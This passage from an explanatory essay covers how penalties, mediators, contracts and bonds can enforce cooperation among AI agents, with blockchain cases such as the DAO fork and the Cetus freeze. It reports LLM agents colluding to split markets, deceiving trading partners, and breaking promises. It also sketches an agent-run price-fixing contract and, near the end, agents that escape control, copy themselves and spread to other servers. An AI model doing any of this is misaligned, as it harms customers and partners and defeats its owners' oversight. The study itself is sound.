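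Punishment has greatly reduced models' earnings in other experiments. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini on its high setting contributed nearly 13 tokens a round but earned less than if every agent had contributed nothing. By the estimate above, punishment eliminated almost all of its possible gain from cooperation. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play ten rounds of a similar game, with and without communication. Communication raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 tokens to 128.

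Madmoun and Lahlou blame exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves tokens from one agent to another, so under the rules of the game only punishment can have pulled the average down. Each agent would have had 200 tokens if nobody had contributed or punished at all. (Their figures need some caution, because in a version with a larger multiplier, full contribution earned 480 tokens when the stated rules imply 800.)

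So AI agents may punish too much, whereas the usual problem is too little punishment. Programmable enforcement could help with this too, because a contract imposes only the penalties in its terms.

### Prevention compared with punishment

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it, and their ranking mostly supports this. The two best mechanisms let agents avoid being cheated, either by handing a trade to the mediator or by dropping an unreliable neighbour, while the two worst relied on agents to start a punishment themselves.

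But the test put penalties at a disadvantage. The added cheaters followed fixed code, so fines could not change their behavior, whereas the mediator prevented them from cheating regardless of their code. The regulator still helped, perhaps because it suspended repeat offenders. The gap between the mediator and the regulator might be smaller with cheaters that respond to losses.

The mediator also had advantages that no real one would have. It was honest, had no bugs, could transfer every good in the market and charged nothing, although real enforcers need an income. On these figures, a fee of about 1.3 utility per mediated trade would have cancelled its advantage over talk. That is about a third of what two agents gain from exchanging one unit each.

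Ng and Shen also tested the mediated market against attackers controlled by a language model. The most damaging version sent honest agents messages that cited real trades and added suspicions nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also made offers it never meant to honour. Together, these tactics lowered honest agents' utility by 13%, to 1,350. None of the attackers tried to bribe the mediator or exploit its code. Ng and Shen didn't test the other mechanisms against these attackers, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from mediation.

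Another version of the attack backfired and raised honest agents' utility by 14%. Ng and Shen ran each version only once and used one model. Given swings of this size, the 7% differences between talk and the regulator, and between talk and contracts, are weak evidence of a real effect. The mediator's 29% lead over talk and the 43% shortfall of sanctions are harder to attribute to chance.

Prevention also works only if a program can carry out both sides of the deal. In the hotel deal, a program could hold the translator's file and the client's 100 dollars and release both at once, so neither party could take the other's share without giving up their own. It couldn't prevent a clumsy translation, because the translator does the work outside the program. A contract could penalize one if an evaluator reported it. Where prevention is possible, though, mistakes do less harm than they do with penalties.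 A mediator that wrongly cancels a trade only makes the parties lose that trade, while a contract that wrongly slashes a deposit takes money from an honest agent.

### Contracts that agents write for themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested whether models can write useful contracts in a more complicated game. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each must give up a chip of the right colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

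Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but these promises aren't binding. Without contracts, models broke 32% of their promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

In the version with code contracts, the players first negotiated which squares each would pay for. Another language model turned the agreement into code, and both players had to approve the code. The game then moved the chips automatically, and a player that had run out of the chips it owed scored zero. Across all boards, code contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

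Code contracts showed the clearest benefit on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players reached the goal 79% of the time with code contracts and 61% of the time without contracts. When they wrote their agreement in ordinary language and a model interpreted it at every move, both finished only 46% of the time.

The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the code contracts. Both kinds fell slightly short of what players needed on average, so players still had to make further trades, and those with ordinary-language contracts made about half as many as those with code. They often cited the contract as their reason for turning down a trade, even though it didn't get them to the goal. A vague agreement can therefore leave agents worse off than no agreement if it makes them think they have already settled everything.

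On boards where only one player needed help, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. The stronger player could have demanded a share of that gain, but the models tended to split the squares evenly. This outcome depended on what the contract could contain, so it offers only limited reassurance about the extortion by contract that theory describes.

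When players could instead promise each other points for reaching the goal, the terms became much more lopsided. Only one side received any points on 39% of the boards with one stronger player, and on 74% for the two Qwen models. A stronger player that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer secured an average of 7.4 points more than it gave. Models may have agreed to fair terms when trading squares mainly because they couldn't work out how to use a better route to get a better deal, which more capable models might be able to do.

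Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing only against a copy of itself, and ran most combinations once per board. A contract between two different models could be harder to negotiate, or one of them might take advantage of the other.

### Penalties against collusion

Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the group. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms, each run by a language model, that sell the same two products and choose how much of each to make. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product and facing little competition. Neither firm has any reason to punish this, because both profit from it at their customers' expense.

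The remedy was a public set of rules that a program applied automatically. The program checked each firm's output, prices and market share for signs of collusion, and moved offenders from a warning to a fine and then to a suspension. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a fined firm could earn back its good standing. As with deposits, the penalties have to be large enough that a firm's expected loss, given the chance of detection, at least equals its gain from colluding.

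Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in various pairs. They scored collusion from 0, for no evidence, to 4, for severe. Without rules, the average was 3.1, and half of the runs showed severe collusion. With automatic penalties, the average fell to 1.8 and the share of severe cases to 5.6%. In the third regime, the firms' instructions forbade collusion but nobody enforced the ban, and collusion was not reliably reduced.

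This is the best evidence so far that language models respond to automatic penalties. It also suggests that telling agents to follow rules isn't enough when they gain by breaking them. The prosocial instructions that Huang and colleagues tested did work well, though, perhaps because they changed the agents' goal rather than only forbidding an action.

But the scores may overstate the improvement, because they measure how far the firms specialise and how concentrated each market is, and the program penalised firms for signs of the same thing. Two firms could avoid both the penalties and a high score by making equal amounts of each product while keeping total output low and prices high.

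Every round, the firms under automatic penalties also received a notice with their current status, a reminder of the penalties and advice on how to recover. Some of the effect may have come from these notices rather than the fines. Running the market with the notices but without the fines would show how much the fines added.

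## Who may set, change and reverse the penalties

In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a program fined colluding firms under rules the researchers had written, and the firms could neither change the rules nor appeal. In a real market, somebody needs the authority to write such rules, and an owner whose agent loses its deposit by mistake will want someone to return it.

On one view, a penalty needs no authority beyond the parties' prior agreement. The translator in the hotel deal accepted the contract and locked up a 40-dollar deposit, so the contract may take the money if the translator misses Friday's deadline. Bushansky (2026), in *Smart Contracts*, finds support for this view in the legal theorist Peter Benson's account of contract, under which the parties transfer rights to each other when they agree. On that account, taking the deposit only completes a transfer the translator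 has already made. Nobody has to judge afterwards whether the translator deserved to lose the money, so there is no judge to bribe. Bushansky compares this approach to the formalism of nineteenth-century contract law, which paid less attention to fairness and circumstances than modern law does.

The opposing view is that a penalty must also be proportionate to the offence, and that those it affects should have a say in the rules, a hearing and a way to correct mistakes. A translation agent that loses its deposit because its server failed has nobody to complain to. Its consent to the penalty also means less if every client offers the same terms.

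Appeals needn't weaken deterrence much. Suppose a contract in the five-agent game catches half of all free riders and wrongly fines 5% of honest agents. The deposit has to exceed 4/(0.50 − 0.05), or 8.9 coins, and honest agents lose an average of 0.44 coins a round. Now add an appeal that returns the deposit in 80% of wrongful cases and 10% of rightful ones. The required deposit rises only to 9.1 coins, and honest agents' average loss falls to 0.09 coins a round. The appeal still costs money to run, and it doesn't help if it returns deposits to free riders as often as to honest agents.

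### Rules that users make themselves

The best-known evidence that users should help make the rules comes from *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She compared communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water. Some had sustained these resources for centuries, while others had failed. In the successful communities, most people subject to the rules could take part in changing them, and there was a cheap local way to settle disputes. Penalties were graduated, meaning they started small and rose with the seriousness of the offence and the number of previous offences.

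One of her cases, taken from Margaret McKean's research on Japanese villages, shows why discretion can matter. The village of Hirano opened its common land on a date set by the headman. One year a guard found about thirty villagers there before that date, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles to support their vegetables because they believed the headman's date was too late to save the crop. Their penalty was a donation to the village school instead of the usual fine. A contract that checked only the date would have imposed the usual fine, whatever their reason for entering early.

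Ostrom argued that people keep obeying costly rules as long as they believe most others do too. A small fine shows an offender that someone is watching, and reassures everyone else, without driving away a person who broke the rule once in an emergency.

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also tested sanctions in the laboratory in 1992, with players who shared a limited resource. Groups that could fine each other but not talk did worse than groups without fines, because they spent so much on fining. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the possible maximum, after subtracting the cost of the fines. But only a few groups made that choice, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

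This evidence comes from people who lived together or met in a laboratory, and graduated sanctions are harder to apply to agents that can change their names. Suppose the fine in the five-agent game is 1 coin for a first offence and 10 for later ones. An agent that returns under a new name after each offence always pays the first-offence fine, so it keeps 3 of the 4 coins it gains each time by free riding. A lenient first fine therefore deters such agents only if a new identity costs more than 3 coins. The regulators in the market experiments could start with a warning because their agents had fixed identities.

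### The DAO theft and the Ethereum split

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum as a smart contract, with members voting on what to finance. On 17 June 2016, Buterin announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that an attacker was draining it. The attacker used a function for splitting off part of the fund and made it call itself repeatedly, so that it paid out many times in one transaction. According to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the attacker took a third of the fund, about 3.6 million ether then worth 50 to 60 million dollars.

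The stolen ether landed in an offshoot of the fund, and the attacker couldn't withdraw it for several weeks. Developers first planned to make the network refuse transactions from the attacker's accounts, but dropped that plan. They then proposed a hard fork, a change to the rules that splits the ledger in two if some operators reject it. At a fixed point, the fork would move all the ether in the DAO and its offshoots to a refund contract without the attacker's signature. Members could then withdraw 1 ether for every 100 of their tokens.

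Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that no single body, including the foundation, could decide whether to fork. The developers used Carbonvote, an online poll that weighted votes by the ether behind them. Its result would set the default in Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, but operators could still choose the other option. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% in favour, a share of the ether that voted. By most accounts, only a small part of all ether voted, and members of the DAO could vote on their own refund.

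The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that about 85% of miners had followed the new version, which had moved about 12 million ether. That was more than the attacker had taken, because it included money that volunteers had removed from the fund for safekeeping. Members had already collected about 4.5 million ether. Six days later, Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation would put its resources into the new version.

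Some users refused to switch and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. The community's declaration of independence describes Carbonvote as unrepresentative and accuses the foundation's leaders of calling the poll unofficial and then relying on it. It also objects that a majority decided one person's ether was worth less than another's, in a worldwide community with no shared idea of right and wrong. Ethereum Classic's principles state that "code is law" and that nobody may reverse a transaction for any reason.

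The losing side in the poll had one unusual protection. People who held ether before the split had coins on both ledgers afterwards, so they could stay with the old rules without giving up what they owned. But the developers hadn't stopped people from copying a transaction from one ledger to the other, and Ethereum Classic blames this for losses to exchanges and thousands of users. Travers Smith adds that the old version never attracted the same following.

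### The Cetus freeze on Sui

On 22 May 2025, an attacker stole 223 million dollars from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The reversal of the theft began with a freeze that nobody had voted on. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reports that validators, working with the Sui Foundation, changed a configuration file so that their software rejected transactions from the attacker's wallets. According to Four Pillars, Sui already had this blocking feature. The change froze about 160 million dollars, but the attacker had already moved some 60 million to Ethereum, out of the validators' reach.

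Blocking the wallets kept the attacker from spending the money but did not return it to its owners. Mysten Labs, the company that originally developed Sui, suggested a way to let a recovery transaction bypass the usual signature check, but withdrew the suggestion within hours, after users objected. Cetus then asked for a vote.

Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* sets out the rules for the vote. Validators voted in proportion to the stake behind them, and the foundation excluded its own stake to stay neutral. People who had entrusted their stake to a validator could move it to another if they disagreed with the validator's vote. To pass, the proposal needed yes or no votes from validators with more than half of the total stake, and more stake behind yes than no, so yes votes with slightly more than a quarter of the total stake could have been enough.

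Votes in favor represented 90.9% of the stake. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that less than 1% of validators voted against, and that the vote closed after two days instead of seven. The upgrade let a chosen address act as each of the attacker's two addresses for one specified transaction. The money went to a wallet that required four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec held two keys each. Cetus reopened 17 days after the theft. Unchained reports that affected investors recovered between 85% and 99% of their positions, with the help of a $30 million loan from the foundation.

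Critics mostly objected to the freeze. In Bitcoinist's *SUI's $220 Million Crypto Hack Fuels Centralization Backlash*, investor Justin Bons argued that validators could block the attacker only because Sui had just 114 of them and its founders controlled, by his figures, over 84% of the staked coins. Amogh Gupta of the Sui Foundation replied that validators who agree aren't necessarily colluding, and that the number of validators is a poor measure of who holds power. Blockworks noted that each validator needed a stake of 30 million SUI, worth about 114 million dollars, which could make validators reluctant to ignore a strong hint from the foundation. Excluding the foundation's stake from the count didn't remove that pressure.

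Aryan Sheikhalian, of the investment firm CMT Digital, told Jakobson that the danger was the precedent. A network that decides to "freeze first, govern later" may intervene in a less obvious case next time, unless it has rules for emergencies. He didn't regard the vote itself as a threat to decentralisation.

Both reversals undid thefts that hardly anyone defended, and in both the money could still be recovered. Neither condition is likely to hold for an ordinary penalty. The DAO attacker had to wait weeks to withdraw, whereas a contract that destroys a 40-dollar deposit at midnight on Friday leaves nothing to return. A contract could instead hold confiscated deposits for a fixed period before paying them out or destroying them, which would make it much easier to correct mistakes without rewriting the ledger.

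### Emergency powers

Some networks' rules now include the power to intervene. In April 2026, part of the money stolen from KelpDAO reached Arbitrum, the rollup discussed earlier. The Arbitrum Security Council froze about 30,766 ether, worth some 71 million dollars, according to its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Travers Smith explains that nine of the council's twelve keys are enough to approve such an action. The council changed a contract, moved the ether without the thief's key and restored the contract in one transaction, without warning users. The wider membership has to vote before anyone can release the money.

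This power is easier to justify than the one on Sui, because the rules provided for it in advance. But Travers Smith suspects that many users didn't know about it. The firm also warns that a council could trace stolen money to the wrong address and take it from an innocent owner, who might then have a claim against the council's members.

Courts can also order a reversal if they can find somebody with the technical means to carry it out. After thieves took $320 million from a service called Wormhole in 2022, the English High Court ordered the company behind another application, Oasis, to use a known flaw in its contracts to recover some of the money. Travers Smith concludes that code is unlikely to finally determine the parties' legal rights, even if they meant it to.

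### Penalties for agents that no court can reach

A court can do little if a victim can't identify anybody to sue. *Whom Do You Sue?*, by the legal scholar Eric Alston, addresses this problem, and Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the argument. An agent's owner may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Some harm also comes from many agents acting at once, none of which does anything wrong on its own.

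Alston proposes that an AI agent post a bond, his term for a deposit, to get the credential it would need to enter a marketplace. The marketplace would hold the money and have first claim on it. If a defined event occurred, the agent would automatically forfeit the bond and could also lose its credential. The bond would cover harm to outsiders as well as to trading partners. Alston regards each part of the proposal as established, citing staking on blockchains and the reserves held back by high-volume commercial marketplaces, but says no other proposal for AI agents combines them all.

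One reason to prefer bonds to lawsuits is that they deter agents better. A lawsuit may come years later and depend on uncertain legal doctrine, while a bond imposes a known loss immediately, on money that the agent itself controls. An agent that chooses actions by their expected payoff can include this loss when it calculates that payoff. Alston therefore prefers bonds even for identifiable owners who have too little money to pay damages.

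The same responsiveness makes the rules easy to game. If a marketplace tries to prevent a crash by penalising agents that sell more than 100 units a minute, they may all sell 99. Alston declines to name an ideal bond for this reason, and expects different marketplaces to keep using different rules, with human judgement where a mechanical trigger is inadequate.

The scheme also can't reach agents that avoid such marketplaces. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, considers agents for which no person or company is answerable. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, responds that capital requirements work only on agents that depend on lawful services. Most of these agents may depend on such services.

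Alston's bonds pass the test of prior agreement, since an agent accepts the rules when it takes the credential. They could still fall short of Ostrom's standards, because the marketplace could write the rules, hold the money and decide whom to exclude. If there is only one large marketplace, refusing its terms means not trading. Letting the agents' owners vote on the rules would help, but weighting votes by deposit favours the rich. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the survey mentioned earlier, describes an alternative in which voting power grows with the square root of a member's tokens. A member with 100 tokens would get 10 votes, but could get 100 by splitting the tokens among 100 false identities.

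### Attaching legal terms to a payment

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that handles disputes outside court, has taken a different approach from Alston's. In June 2026, it and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to connect agents' deals to existing law.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a protocol in which an agent retrieves the terms of a deal and checks them against a digital fingerprint before paying. The payment record then includes the fingerprint, and both sides keep a copy of the terms, so either can show which terms applied if they later disagree. The terms can name the governing law and a procedure for settling disputes.

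The Legal Context Protocol imposes no penalties and can't block a payment. As the association itself points out, it makes the agreement provable but does not make it enforceable. Under *Level 4* of the specification, which is for complex deals, the parties can add links to arbitration, escrow, or services for returns and claims if they choose.

In the hotel deal, the terms could excuse a delay caused by a server failure and name an arbitrator to decide whether the server had failed. That would give the translator a hearing and a way to correct a mistake. But few owners would pay to arbitrate a 40-dollar dispute, and the specification acknowledges that settling disputes afterwards is uneconomic for high-volume, low-value deals. It suggests having a trusted program compare what was promised with what was delivered, but that again raises the question of who checks and who pays.

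The protocol also helps little against an owner that nobody can find or force to pay, which is the case Alston's bonds are meant to cover. A marketplace could combine the two by holding the bond, imposing small penalties automatically, and letting an arbitrator decide large or disputed ones under terms that both sides can prove. Someone would still have to fund the arbitrator. The association earns fees from arbitration, so it isn't a disinterested judge of how much arbitration agents need.

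### Whose consent counts

So far, "the translator accepted the terms" has meant that a program signed a contract that put its owner's money at risk. Suppose the owner had told it to risk no more than 20 dollars on a deposit, and it locked up 40. The owner didn't agree to that, but the client can't see the owner's private instructions and would reasonably rely on the program's signature. If the owner can cancel the penalty afterwards, the deposit doesn't protect the client, and if not, the owner pays for the program's mistake.

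It seems fairer for the owner to bear the loss, since the owner chose the agent and could have limited its wallet to 20 dollars. The Legal Context Protocol doesn't settle the matter because, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, it doesn't solve problems with an agent's authority or its model's mistakes.

The other party also needs to know whom it is dealing with. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer scientists usually model only the agent and its user or programmer, whereas the law of agency also protects third parties. A client may not want to do business with a particular owner, but can't refuse if the agent conceals whom it works for.

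People outside the contract have not consented to it. Suppose two firms' agents each sell 500 translations a month at 100 dollars each, and each translation costs 90 dollars to produce. They agree to charge 130, which raises each firm's monthly profit from 5,000 to 20,000 dollars if clients keep buying. A firm that secretly charged 129 could take all 1,000 jobs and earn 39,000. To prevent this, each firm deposits 20,000 dollars in a contract that confiscates the deposit if the firm charges less than 130. Undercutting no longer pays, and clients pay an extra 30,000 dollars a month.

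Both firms accepted these rules, and the contract applies them without exception. But a court would refuse to enforce such a deal, as it would the bidding ring that Matsushima and Noda describe. The parties' consent can therefore justify a penalty only to the extent that they alone bear its effects.

Protecting outsiders is difficult in practice. Competition authorities can punish the firms if they can identify them and prove the agreement. If they can't, the only way to stop the contract may be for the blockchain's operators to block it, as Sui's validators blocked the attacker. Action against overpriced translations is much less likely to get 90.9% of a vote than action against a theft, especially if validators earn fees from the deals. Alston's bonds could compensate the clients, but somebody would first have to define a trigger that distinguishes collusion from a genuine rise in costs.

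### Agents that nobody can stop

The problem gets harder if an agent has no owner to fine. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argued that such access could create new ways for AI to cause harm. Juels belongs to the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of universities and companies. In June 2026, IC3 researchers warned of one such danger in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, "unstoppable autonomous agents" that nobody can shut down and that may hold their own cryptocurrency. Somebody could build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could become one by escaping its owner's control and copying itself elsewhere.

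A company that runs a marketplace can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised network may have no such company. Ruining the agent's reputation comes too late to prevent the harm. The survey therefore recommends limits that take effect sooner, such as spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual. Like a deposit, these limits have to be in place before the agent escapes.

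It is also unclear whom the law could hold responsible. According to the survey, American rules on money transmission cover businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency, but not people who only use it. An agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly looks like a user. Prosecutors have brought cases against people behind services that conceal where cryptocurrency comes from, arguing that they ran a business and did not just publish code. If no person directs the agent, this reasoning may apply to nobody.

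The survey cites evidence that AI models can already copy themselves on a single machine. In another study it cites, models could do many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but couldn't complete the whole sequence, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. Alston's proposal relies on the same kind of barrier, since an agent without a credential couldn't enter the marketplace.
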